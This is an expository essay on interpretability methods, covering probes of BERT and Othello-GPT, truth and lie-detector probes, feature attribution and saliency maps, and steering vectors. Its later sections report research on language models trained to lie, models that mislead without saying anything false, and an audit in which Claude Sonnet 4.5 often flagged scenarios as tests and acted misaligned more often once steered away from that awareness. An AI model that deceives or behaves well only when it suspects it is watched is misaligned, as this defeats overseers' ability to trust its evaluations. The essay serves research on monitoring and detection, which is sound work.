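Parts of speech matter a great deal for word prediction. Phrase boundaries do not seem to matter at this point in the network, although probes find them with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with about 59 per cent for guessing. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it harmed word prediction, though six is a small sample for such a test.

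"Amnesic Probing" concludes that dependency information is important too, but the evidence for that is thin. Erasing this information meant removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, which leaves little of them, and removing as many random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. When the word was hidden from BERT, as in its training, both removals left the same accuracy, 4.7 per cent.

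The damage from removing part-of-speech information also fits what was removed. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, its accuracy fell from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. It began to replace small grammatical words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". A general loss of quality would probably not have produced this pattern.

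A null result is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did reduce accuracy. The method also erases only what a linear probe can find, along with anything correlated with it, and later layers can sometimes recover what was erased from an earlier one. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that BERT does not use phrase boundaries.

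### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own. The trapped discs flip to the mover's colour, so one move can change squares on the far side of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, such as A4, and included neither the rules nor a description of the board. Training reduced the share of illegal moves among the model's top predictions from 93 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Memorising games can't explain this result, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening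 moves still made only 0.02 per cent illegal predictions.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates between 20.4 and 23.1 per cent, depending on the layer, only slightly better than the 26.7 to 28.9 per cent of linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. On the untrained network they were still wrong more than 25 per cent of the time, so the probes themselves had not learned the rules of Othello. These results suggested that Othello-GPT tracks the board in a nonlinear code.

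Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted this and looked at individual neurons. One responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. Black and white alternate turns, so the neuron's response depended on which discs belonged to the player about to move.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained new linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. The error rate fell to 0.4 per cent at the best layer.

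The old labels had made the task impossible for a linear probe. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe with access to both numbers computes am + bt + c and outputs "black" if the result is positive. To get both kinds of black disc right, it needs a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. To get both kinds of white disc right, it needs a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which gives c < 0, so no choice of weights works for all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can combine m and t, and Nanda suspected that the successful nonlinear probes had done this.

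Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white could therefore reasonably have concluded that Othello-GPT had no internal representation of the board, when they had only guessed the wrong concept. Garg shows why this conclusion would have been convincing. The linear black-and-white probe gets 74 per cent of squares right, while a baseline that records who placed each disc but ignores all flips gets 80 per cent. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", the linear probe gets 99 per cent and the same kind of baseline gets 81.

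The opposite error is also possible. The nonlinear probes showed that the board could be recovered, but they suggested the wrong form for its representation because they did part of the computation themselves.

### Did the researchers find the network's own concept?

Both teams also tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board state that their probes decode. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the edited board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked for boards that cannot arise in a real game, where the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

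Nanda and colleagues only added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without this change. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave an average of 0.02 errors.

A realist about interpretation thinks that a network has its own concepts, which an interpretation can get right or wrong. Othello-GPT looks like good evidence for that view. The researchers started with the concepts that seemed natural to them, "black" and "white", but the network turned out to be organised around "mine" and "yours". Some of its attention heads (the components that draw on earlier moves) use only the current player's moves or only the opponent's, which fits "mine" and "yours" better. Before the result was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had also predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something from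 an underlying linear code.

There also seems to be only one such code, at least where researchers have looked for a second. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained linear probes on the fifth layer, which were correct 99.4 per cent of the time, and then erased their directions. New probes trained on what remained were correct 33 per cent of the time, the accuracy expected from guessing among three labels.

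However, editing the board with the black-and-white probe worked almost exactly as well as editing it with the mine-and-yours probe, so the interventions do not favour either set of labels. The two sets also contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. The argument for "mine" and "yours" is that the code is simpler, since their probe needs only one direction where the black-and-white probe needs a hidden layer.

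Nanda and colleagues suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. This could be a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula.

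However, one reason to prefer the simpler code does not depend on human taste. Each transformer layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input, so later layers can read a direction directly, but they would first have to compute "black" from two directions. This supports a modest realism, on which it is a fact about Othello-GPT that its later layers can directly read one variable and not the other. It gives less support to the word "mine". The network plays both sides, so "the colour of whoever moves next" is a more careful label.

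The board explains only part of how Othello-GPT chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often settles on the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable. It may have simpler methods for a crowded board, although editing its representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer version has a linear code for the board that plays no causal role in choosing the next move. Success with Othello also doesn't show that other concepts have linear codes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists counterexamples, including language models that represent numbers along a spiral when they add.

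### Probes for truth and belief

Researchers can check a probe of an Othello model against the real board, but nobody has a similar record of what a language model believes. A probe trained on statements that people have labeled true or false learns to match what people think is true, which may differ from what the model has stored.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

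[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The method answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When a misleading prompt gave one model, UnifiedQA, a series of wrong answers, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

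Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as containing the letter k, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms would then be zero for every question, so this probe would score as well as a perfect truth probe.

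The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect which word had been added, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers note that even this interpretation is uncertain, because the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

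They expect the problem to persist even with better formulas. Representing what writers believe can help a model predict text by many of them, and the beliefs of a consistent character follow the same logic as the model's own. Logical consistency therefore leaves a large equivalence class, as defined in the previous section, and truth is only one member of it.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tests contrast-consistent search and a method by Azaria and Mitchell that uses labels. It reports that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways" and argues that such methods would probably fail even if language models do have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann do not deny that models have beliefs, and in a summary of the work, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they reject several well-known arguments that models lack them.

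As in the Othello case, a probe can fail on new data because two properties had the same labels in its training data. Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on statements without the word "not". The probe could learn truth, or it could learn a property shared by true statements without "not" and false statements with it. This second property is the exclusive-or (XOR) of truth and negation, and it gives the wrong answer on every negated statement. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found in a small artificial network that a probe could read both a plain property and an XOR of this kind, but that the XOR needed much larger weights. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train a probe, so it will probably learn the plain property.

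More varied training data removes the ambiguity, and some truth probes do transfer well. Garg re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier that saw only the wording scored 97 to 99 per cent, so a probe's success on them shows little. But probes trained on those statements were also 97 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where the wording classifier did no better than chance. Probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities scored 96 to 99 per cent on negated translations. This is good evidence that the models have a direction related to truth across topics. But these statements are simple facts on which models and people would normally agree, so the results do not show that the direction tracks a model's beliefs when they differ from people's.

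### Probes as monitors

Some users of probes care only about prediction. A company might want a warning when a chatbot is lying, regardless of what the probe detects inside the model. Probes suit this purpose because the model has already computed the activations, so reading them takes little extra compute.

Even then, a high score may not justify looking inside the model. In 2024, Chen and colleagues built probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. Garg found that a simple classifier using only the words of the conversation reached 92 to 98 per cent. The test conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attributes, so they could not show whether the probes had any advantage over the word classifier. When Garg trained the word classifier on conversations from a different chatbot, its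 accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent.

*Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on a larger scale. It compared two kinds of activation probe with a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers, and with a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. One set of tests used prompts that gave models many motives to lie. The other used 13 models that researchers had trained to lie and whose written reasoning they had checked to confirm that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Many earlier test models had failed that check, so earlier results about lie detection are hard to interpret.

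*Did you lie?*, the team's summary on LessWrong, reports that the detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lie. When the lying came from training, the probes and the probability classifier all did much worse. Only the judge still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Part of its advantage came from how the team selected the models, whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. The team concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

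This is a serious problem for monitoring, because the lies that matter most are unlikely to resemble the ones in the training set. A monitor can also be built to detect the wrong thing. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false, so even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception.

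This problem is called distribution shift, meaning that the data in use differ from the training data. A lower probe score after a shift does not by itself show that the network's representation has changed. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which required inferring how much the studies really differed. On noisier data, a probe for one quantity needed in this calculation explained 40 per cent of the variation, down from 64. But the most that could be explained from the input had also fallen, from 82 to 47 per cent, and the probe's share of the available gap was about the same as before.

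This is somewhat reassuring for someone who wants to know what the network represents, but someone who relies on the probe's warnings still gets worse ones. More varied training data may fix a probe that tracks the wrong property, but no probe can recover information that the new inputs don't contain.

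## What does a feature attribution score tell us?

Researchers use probes to find out what information a network's activations carry, and feature attribution to find out which parts of the input an output depended on. In the phrase "feature attribution" only, "feature" means a part of the input, such as a word in an email or a pixel in a photograph. An attribution method takes a network f and an input x with parts x₁ to x_d, and gives each part a score for its contribution to the output f(x). For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map.

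People have used feature attribution scores in cancer diagnosis, hospital alerts and the design of clinical trials, so it matters what we can infer from a high or low score.

### Three ways to compute a score

Consider two simple spam filters that look for the words "free" and "prize". Let x₁ be 1 if an email contains "free" and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ do the same for "prize". The AND filter outputs 1, meaning spam, only if both words are present. The OR filter outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Both can be written as formulas that also accept values between 0 and 1:

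AND(x) = x₁x₂  OR(x) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

The email to explain contains both words, so x = (1, 1) and both filters output 1.

Gradient saliency scores each input by the slope of the output at x, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. For the AND filter, the slope for "free" is x₂ = 1. For the OR filter, it is 1 − x₂ = 0, and the slope for "prize" is also 0. The OR filter's scores therefore suggest that neither word matters, although an email with neither word would not count as spam. Small changes to either input don't affect the output because it is already at its maximum, a problem called saturation.

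Integrated gradients deals with saturation by choosing a baseline x′, which represents the absence of the inputs, and averaging the slope along a straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here the natural baseline is (0, 0), an email with neither word. At a fraction α of the way along the line, both inputs equal α. The AND filter's slope for "free" is α, which averages 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1. The OR filter's slope is 1 − α, which also averages 0.5.

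Shapley values come from a 1953 paper in game theory on how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where N is the set of all d inputs. In words, the method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when input i arrives. With the AND filter, "free" adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, so its score is 0.5. With the OR filter, it adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, so its score is again 0.5. Because the number of orders grows so quickly, people usually approximate Shapley values, most often with a method called SHAP.

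### Equal scores from different functions

Integrated gradients and Shapley values thus give each word a score of 0.5 in both filters. Deleting "prize" from the email lowers the AND filter's output from 1 to 0 but leaves the OR filter's output at 1. We therefore can't tell from the score which filter produced it or what deleting the word would do, and reading 0.5 as the effect of deletion would be wrong for both filters.

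Both methods calculate these scores correctly. Both are complete, which means that the scores add up to the output for x minus the output for the baseline, a difference of 1 here. Both also give equal scores to inputs that play the same role. Any method with these two properties has to give each word 0.5. The scores lose information because a function of d yes-or-no inputs has 2ᵈ output values, and the method summarises them in d scores. Many functions have the same scores, so the scores don't determine which of those functions the network computes.

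The plain gradient does distinguish these two filters, and it correctly predicts the effect of deleting either word alone. But for deleting both words, adding the slopes predicts a fall of 2 for the AND filter and no fall for the OR filter, whereas both outputs fall by 1.

The scores also depend on how the researcher defines an absent input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common choices. The researcher can replace the absent inputs with values from other examples, even if the combination is unrealistic, or average the output over real examples that have the same values for the present inputs. The two methods agree in general only if the inputs are statistically independent.

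Suppose a third filter looks only at "free", so that f(x) = x₁, and that half of all emails contain both words and half contain neither. Under the first choice, "free" gets 0.5 and "prize" gets 0. Under the second, v is 0.5 when nothing is known and 1 once either word is known to be present, so each word gets 0.25, although the filter ignores "prize". The second result is reasonable as a description of the data, because "prize" perfectly predicts the filter's output, but it is misleading as a description of the filter. The first choice describes the filter better, but it requires running the filter on emails that contain "prize" without "free", which never occur.

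Choices like this help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should state the ones behind it.

### Saliency maps that survive randomised weights

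A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether the map changed. The dead-salmon paper later recommended this kind of comparison with randomised networks for interpretability in general.

They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, starting from the layers nearest the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. The plain gradient maps changed substantially, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network and produces cleaner pictures, hardly changed even when every weight was random.

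In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a zero looks like, for example, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. They also showed that several kinds of saliency map look much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any network. A person who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network based its answer on the bird.

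With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores became scrambled. The maps before and after still resembled each other when the researchers ignored the signs, but when they kept them, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A linear model f(x) = w · x shows why. Its integrated gradients are (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ, so with random weights and a black baseline, the map is the original image multiplied by noise, which leaves the image visible.

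Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a standard picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a good map of a random network might too, so the two maps can look alike even when the method works. They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on this task because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the test, done carefully, may be too easy to tell methods apart.

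Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the randomisation test. A method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score, because its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common. Randomising the upper layers also changes the network's output less than one would expect. In ResNet-34, a network whose connections let signals skip layers, the scores for the 1,000 possible labels remained correlated after the researchers randomised a layer, so an accurate map should also stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues then ranked the methods by blurring patches of the image and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, the opposite of its ranking under randomisation.

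Some researchers have tried to fix the randomisation test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise and another that avoids the biased similarity measures. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that methods which score inputs by removing them, such as Shapley values, reliably pass the test.

This dispute weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but not the more general finding of Adebayo and colleagues that nobody can judge a saliency map by how sensible it looks. Passing the test is also only weak evidence in a method's favor, because noise passes it too.

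### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Suppose two models predict the benefit of a drug from its dose x. One computes f(x) = x and the other g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both predict a benefit of 1 at a dose of 1, and a benefit of 0 at the baseline dose of 0. The dose is the only input, so any complete attribution method must give it a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models. But if the dose is raised to 1.1, the first model's prediction rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.88.

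Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is very general. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. The baseline can be a distribution of examples, so a complete method's scores must add up to f(x) minus the average output over that distribution. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, a linear method gives each input the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

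The theorem also assumes that the inputs are continuous and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

Now suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near x, such as whether its output rises or falls with the dose. The user applies some rule to the attribution scores to decide. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the rule correctly accepts it. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models with the second behaviour, that the rule correctly rejects the first. The theorem states that

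specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the model and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. So in the worst case, no rule based on the scores can beat guessing.

The proof works like the drug example. Since the score depends partly on the baseline, we can change a model far from x to give the score any desired value without changing the model's behaviour near x. So for any two behaviours near x, there is a model with the first and a model with the second that receive the same score. A rule that uses only the score must reject the first behaviour with the same probability p for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p.

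A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The scores alone could not justify this conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show that it was false.

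The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might not produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined simple models and trained networks. For the family axⁿ − x, with a random value of a, they proved that for suitable baselines the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods that look only near x, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

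The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove can always detect whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore too broad. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the spam filters, whose inputs are yes or no, although attribution fails on them for a similar reason.

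Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state what they want to know, then, if possible, test it directly by running the model on changed inputs. For example, a hospital might suspect that a network relies on a ten-pixel watermark in an X-ray. If the network's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5 per cent change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1 per cent. This test gives no false positives and detects over 90 per cent of real cases.

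### Deletion tests and retraining

Researchers often evaluate attribution methods by deletion as well. They delete the inputs with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes, assuming that a better method will find the inputs whose removal changes it most.

A network's response to a damaged input may be poor evidence of how it handles normal ones. If someone covers a dog's face with a black square, a classifier may become less confident because it had relied on the face, because its training photographs contained no black squares, or because the square looks like a television. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches instead of blank ones to make the images more realistic, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

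Retraining tests, such as ROAR ("remove and retrain"), are a more thorough solution. Researchers use an attribution method to find the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, and replace those pixels with an uninformative value. They then train a new network on the altered images and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with random pixels removed. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, the unfamiliarity of such images can no longer explain a drop in accuracy.

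However, with retraining, the test measures whether the deleted pixels contained information that a network could not get elsewhere, which is a fact about the data. For example, the third spam filter looks only at "free", even though "free" and "prize" always appear together, so an attribution method that gives all the credit to "free" is correct. If researchers delete "free" from every email and train a new filter, it will learn to use "prize" and be just as accurate. The retraining test would then count a correct attribution as a failure.

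Evaluations of language models have similar problems. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined an existing test that blanks out words at random, with probabilities that depend on each word's attribution score. They found that the test favored methods that gave high scores to many words. On film reviews, it kept about 80 words on average with random scores and about 18 with integrated gradients. Random scores did better than integrated gradients (0.132 against 0.089) on whether the kept words were enough to preserve the model's prediction.

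Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same expected share of words. They tested eight methods against random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets that included film reviews, yes-or-no questions and biographies. When they kept the words with high scores, all eight methods beat random scores on average. Integrated gradients got 0.504 on one model, against 0.427 for random scores, and 0.458 against 0.365 on the other.

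The results were weaker when Huang and Chan removed the words with high scores and measured how much the prediction changed. Integrated gradients got 0.864 against 0.779 for random scores on one model, but both got 0.499 on the other. The best result on each model, 0.919 and 0.520, came from a new method they had designed. In both tests, attribution scores beat random scores mainly when more than about half the words were kept or removed. So the scores contain some information about which words matter, but the few words with the highest scores may not be the most important. The test also still blanks out words, and the models rarely if ever saw text with blanked-out words in training.

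### Asking the question that the score answers

Defenders of attribution can reply that many of these failures come from asking the wrong question. In the drug example, a score of 1 correctly measures how much more benefit the model predicts at this dose than at no dose, but it doesn't measure the effect of a slightly higher dose. Similarly, giving each word 0.5 is a fair way to divide the credit for a spam verdict between two words that play the same role. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what quantity they are trying to estimate, and attribution scores are much less misleading when they do.

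Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this with real failures of small language models. They asked why a model preferred a particular wrong token to a particular right one. If ℓ is the model's raw score for a token, the quantity to explain is

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token)

They divided this difference among the prompt's tokens using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time.

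In one case, the user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly did. This suggests that the small model gave too little weight to the instruction. Underweighting the instruction was the most common pattern across the study's four benchmarks.

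Tan and colleagues could recognise a pattern from the input tokens' scores alone in most of the instruction-following, coding and computer-use cases they analysed. They could not explain many errors in mathematics, even after tracing the scores through the intermediate layers. For example, the scores did not show why a model wrote the wrong digit while computing 1.0175²⁰.

Tan and colleagues could analyse only 17.0 to 40.7 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, because each failure had to be correctable by replacing a single token. They also identified the patterns by reading the heatmaps themselves, so some patterns may reflect what they expected to see. They got better evidence by masking the tokens with the highest scores. On average, masking about two tokens was enough to make the model stop preferring the wrong token, a result that someone fixing a prompt can use directly.

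### Attribution under the two standards

Attribution can therefore be instrumentally adequate for a narrow purpose that someone has checked, such as finding words in a prompt to rewrite, but not as a general guide to how an output will respond to changes. This limit has been proved for complete and linear methods, unless the user knows something more about the model. Sarpong and Commey note that people can alter a heatmap almost at will with negligible effect on the prediction, so even a useful score can be unsafe to rely on if someone has a motive to mislead.

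However, an attribution score doesn't establish ontological faithfulness, because it doesn't identify any variable inside the network. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients and, given the same baseline, the same integrated gradients and Shapley values. The two audio networks from earlier, whose codes differ by a rotation, would get identical scores on every clip, so these methods can't show which code a network uses. Layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation do depend on a network's internal structure, but they still produce a list of scores for parts of the input.

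It would be unfair to call this a failure of the heatmap, since any claim about concepts comes from the person interpreting it. For the image models that relied on anglers' fingers to recognise fish, a map that highlights the fingers would be a valuable warning. But concluding that the model has a concept of fingers goes beyond what the map shows, because the map would look the same if the model were responding to skin colour, or to pale stripes next to something shiny.

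Researchers can also compute attribution scores for features inside a network, and when they label those features, they do make claims about concepts. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for features found by sparse autoencoders and compared the scores with the effects of changing the features directly. SHAP detected sentiment that the researchers had inserted into a text but could not locate sentiment that they had deleted. How well attribution methods agreed with each other did not predict how well they agreed with the measured effects. So even when several methods pick out the same feature, a researcher still has to change it to see how the network responds.

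## If a vector controls behaviour, has a concept been found?

Changing something inside a network and watching the output is more direct than scoring its inputs. Physicists do much the same with things they can't see, and in *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that this kind of manipulation is the strongest evidence that such things are real. If his argument carries over to neural networks, a vector that reliably controls refusals is good evidence that the model has a refusal concept.

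### Hacking's argument

Hacking's favourite example was the electron. Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, retells the experiment that convinced Hacking. Physicists at Stanford were looking for fractional electric charges on a metal sphere. They first neutralised the charge already on it by spraying it with electrons and positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real".

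The physicists were using electrons to study something else, not testing whether electrons exist. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, explains that they could do so because they knew some "home truths" about electrons, such as their mass and charge. People can accept these simple facts about what electrons do without accepting a full theory of electrons. So Hacking's argument requires researchers not only to produce an effect on demand but also to know some of a thing's causal properties well enough to build on them.

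The variable that a steering vector supposedly changes may not exist, even though the vector itself is a list of numbers that a researcher has computed. To apply Hacking's argument to a "refusal variable", researchers would need home truths about it, such as what sets its value and which later computations use it. They would also need some assurance that every successful intervention acts on the same variable.

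Gelfert argues that manipulation can't provide that assurance. The police in Victorian London used the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a series of murders. If each murder had a different culprit, the name referred to nobody. Quasi-particles in physics are similar. In a semiconductor, for example, a missing electron behaves like a positively charged particle, which physicists call a hole. Engineers can move holes with an electric field, but what actually moves is a large number of electrons.

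Holes may be real as a collective effect, but someone who took them for particles would still be wrong about what the material contains. The 11 refusal directions described earlier raise the same worry, because pushing along any of them makes the model refuse. Philosophers have recently added conditions to Hacking's criterion. One of these, according to *Making the unreal real*, is that the entities can be counted, and it is not obvious how many refusal variables there are.

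### Building a steering vector

Researchers usually build a steering vector by the same kind of subtraction that gave the refusal direction, but with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For n pairs with activations hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻, the vector is

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

While the model runs, researchers replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push along the vector v and a negative α reverses its direction. Suppose h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, −0.8) and α = 2. The new activation is (3.2, −0.6). The change has length 2 and the original activation has length 2.24, so the change is 89 per cent as long as the original activation, which is a very strong push.

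The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, whether or not the researcher noticed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions that a linear probe's weights can also serve as a steering vector, in which case the vector inherits any shortcut the probe learned.

Choosing the steering strength α takes trial and error, because steering has no effect when α is too small and produces gibberish when it is too large. In the forum experiments described in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the usable range was narrower for larger models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering often works even when a concept only partly meets the conditions for being a linear direction. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the network stores the concept along that direction.

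### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios that gave it an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80 per cent of the time it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The auditors wanted to know whether it would behave just as well if it didn't suspect a test.

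The auditors collected 14 vectors that might be related to evaluation awareness. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Four came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered away from one vector at a time, at every token.

All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8 or 9 per cent at most, while most left it at zero or between 1 and 5 per cent. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the scenarios without steering. The auditors also steered with ten randomly chosen features, scaled to the same length as the other features. These reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself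 explain the result.

This result was useful by the instrumental standard. It suggested that the perfect score depended partly on something these vectors change, so the test might overstate how well the model behaves in real use. Advocates of pragmatic interpretability (discussed later) often cite the audit for this reason.

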